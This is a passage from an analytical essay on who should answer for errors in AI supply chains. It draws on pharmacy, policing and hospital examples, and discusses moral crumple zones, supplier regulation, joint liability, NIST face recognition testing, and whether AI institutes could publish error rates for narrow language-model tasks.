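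Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of *rule debt*, which builds up when company rules move from managed software into instructions for agents. If someone at the pharmacy tells its agent to skip the pharmacist's check for repeat prescriptions, that instruction becomes company policy, but it may have no owner, version history or test record. An integrator that answers for everything would have to find and test such instructions. The paper is theoretical, though, and while it predicts where accountability will stay, it does not predict whether the organisation that keeps it can do the checking.

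The main weakness of this position is that it makes the careful pharmacy pay for the developer's secret change. The developer pays nothing, so it has little reason to spend the $5,000.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation that has to answer for a component may pass the blame to an employee. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this pattern by comparison with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest the output takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

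One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. Many people blamed the operators. A police officer who reads a "93% match" as a 93% chance of guilt makes a similar mistake about what a display means.

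Elish's idea does not excuse everyone who handles the output. Fargo's detectives could have asked West Fargo which image it had searched, but an immigration officer whose app shows a name with no indication of its reliability has much less to go on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that human oversight is meaningful only if reviewers can see what the system is doing and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act. If the careless pharmacy made one pharmacist approve 600 labels an hour, she would have six seconds for each. Blaming her for the label would hide the pharmacy's decision not to test.

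A small company can be in the same position as that pharmacist. Patients and regulators can easily identify the pharmacy, but not the developer that changed the filter.

### Making suppliers answer for what only they could find

The case for supplier responsibility is that duties should fall on the party with knowledge and control. Only the developer knew that it had changed the filter, and nobody else could reverse the change.

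*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for a moderate version in regulated industries. The firm that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also hold suppliers to account according to their contribution to the risk, their knowledge and control, and their ability to prevent harm. The paper describes two ways regulators could do this.

One approach is to regulate the contracts between firms and their providers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource work to ensure that the provider discloses developments that could materially affect its performance and gives auditors and the regulator access. Providers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A similar rule for medicines could give even a small pharmacy notice of the filter change.

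The other is direct supervision. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, rehearse failures and submit to a regulator's review. According to a forecast in the July 2026 paper, Britain would designate major AI providers by the end of that year. But like the EU's DORA, the regime mainly aims to keep services running, rather than to check whether a model's answers are right.

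The paper acknowledges that foreign governments may object to such supervision, and that suppliers could face overlapping or contradictory national rules. It also expresses doubt that regulators have enough expertise, and suggests that major AI providers might have to analyse system-wide risks themselves. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, which does not make the suggestion wrong. But a regulator that relied on suppliers' analysis would need a way to check it.

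Proof is a more serious difficulty. The careful pharmacy has a test that found no fault and an injured patient, while the developer has the record of the filter change. The developer could also avoid creating some of the evidence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that firms may prefer ignorance because careful monitoring can produce evidence of their own liability. A supplier should therefore answer for defects it could have found as well as those it did find.

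A court or regulator could also presume that the supplier was at fault when an integrator shows that it tested properly and received no notice of a later change. The supplier could rebut this with its records. Only the careful pharmacy would benefit from the presumption, so integrators would have a reason to test and keep the results.

### Making both liable in full

The argument for joint liability is that victims usually can't tell which company caused the error and shouldn't have to. Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court gave the classic defence in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), a case about a new car with faulty brakes. Ford said it left the final inspection and adjustments to its dealers. The court held that both Ford and the dealer could be strictly liable. Traynor reasoned that this protected the injured driver and was fair to the companies, which could divide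 the costs between themselves as they continued to do business.

That reasoning is weaker when a pharmacy has accepted a large developer's standard terms, because the cap on the developer's liability may leave the pharmacy paying most of the cost. Joint liability would give the developer a stronger reason to prevent the error if it could not use those terms to pass on to the pharmacy the cost of defects that only the developer could find.

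Conversely, if the careless pharmacy goes bankrupt, the developer would pay the full $300,000, including the share owed because the pharmacy didn't run a test it should have run. The developer might respond by raising prices for everyone or refusing small customers. Requiring integrators to carry insurance for dangerous uses would reduce this risk, if insurers would sell it.

Victims also need more than money. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm: *recourse* stops it, *repair* corrects it, *reparation* compensates for it and *prevention* keeps it from happening. The paper illustrates these with an invented hospital supply chain, in which one company's software transcribes doctors' speech into patient records and another's uses the records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update improves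 the transcription overall but makes it worse at some medical terms for doctors with certain accents. The sepsis predictions become less accurate at some hospitals, which cancel their contracts with the sepsis company.

| Response | Who could provide it in the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Recourse | The hospital could stop using either product, or the sepsis company could stop using dictated notes |
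| Repair | The speech company could fix its model, or the sepsis company could make its own less sensitive to such changes |
| Reparation | Whichever company is liable, if somebody can trace the fault |
| Prevention | All of them, by disclosing updates and testing the products together |

Joint liability would help an injured patient, who could claim compensation without first tracing the fault. But it would not help the sepsis company find out why its predictions had become worse. The two companies might not know about each other, so the speech company might never learn that it had something to fix.

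Merging the companies might not help. Hopkins and colleagues expect a single owner to make repairs more easily but to have little incentive to admit fault or pay compensation. In a competitive market, a hospital could switch to another sepsis product more easily, but the new one might rely on the same faulty transcripts. They reason from a hypothetical case, so how often either outcome occurs remains unknown.

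### What NIST's face recognition tests measure

The best evidence for shared testing comes from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit algorithms without revealing their code. NIST runs the algorithms on the same collections of photos and publishes the results, which a small police force can read without paying for a test.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains two main measurements for database searches: the false positive rate and the miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Both count only faces that score at or above a set threshold. NIST also publishes results without a threshold for uses such as police investigations, where a person reviews the most similar faces.

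The best algorithms make very few errors in these tests. *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that one from NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false positive rate of 0.1% in 2024. By August 2026, the gaps between vendors were narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). That month, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in all the mugshot tests, including one with a database of 12 million people, and had cut errors on border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The announcement gives no error rates, so a buyer would have to look them up in NIST's tables.

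According to Singal (2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*), face recognition tests that compare one photo with another still show differences between demographic groups. In October, NIST set a new minimum accuracy that developers must reach on these one-to-one tests before they can enter the tests that search a database (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

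Shared tests can also show how much one supplier's products differ. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), one NEC algorithm missed twenty times as many people as another, although it processed photos much faster.

### Why a good laboratory score is not enough

A police force may use an algorithm on photos very different from those NIST tested. Even in the laboratory, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to tell apart from a false match, so a human had to decide.

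False positives can also become more common as the database grows. If every comparison with a stranger has the same small chance of a false match, a search of 12 million people will produce false positives about twelve times as often as a search of one million, so a rate of 0.1% would rise to about 1.2%. Some algorithms adjust their scores to limit this effect.

In one example from NIST, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a false match but cannot explain most of the gap. Because the mix of people in the database affects these rates, NIST warns that they don't generalise to other databases.

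An integrator must also choose a threshold, and the right one depends on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. Suppose a police force sets its threshold at 93, and its supplier then installs a better version that gives everyone higher scores. The figures below are invented.

| Setup | People missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, threshold 93 | 6% | 1% |
| New version, threshold 93 | 1% | 15% |
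| New version, threshold 97 | 2% | 1% |

NIST could correctly rank the new version above the old one, yet a force that kept the old threshold would get fifteen times as many false positives. The force could discover this by searching for 40 people who are not in its database, which should produce about six false positives instead of none or one. This check takes little effort, and NIST cannot do it for the force because NIST does not have the force's database or settings.

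### Whether AI institutes do the same for language models

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, both test language models, sometimes before release. They have focused on dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on how easily users can defeat a model's safeguards. In 2025, CAISI also compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. But neither body appears to publish regularly updated error rates for everyday tasks such as translating medicine labels or reading payslips.

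Part of the reason is that a face search is one task with a clear right answer, while people use language models for thousands of tasks. An institute could not test them all, but it could choose a few narrow tasks where errors are dangerous and many integrators need the same evidence. For medicine labels, it could keep a secret set of common instructions with approved translations, run the instructions through each model and publish the results.

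Such a test could have found the careful pharmacy's problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one label in 20,000, a tester needs to check about 60,000 labels. At two minutes each, the pharmacist would need 2,000 hours to read them, but a program could compare standard phrases with approved translations. If an error rate of one label in 25 had been published, the careless pharmacy could not have used ignorance as an excuse.

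The institute would have to test the service that customers use, often and without notice. If it had tested only models that developers submitted, as NIST does with face recognition algorithms, it would have missed the filter change, because the developer told nobody about it.
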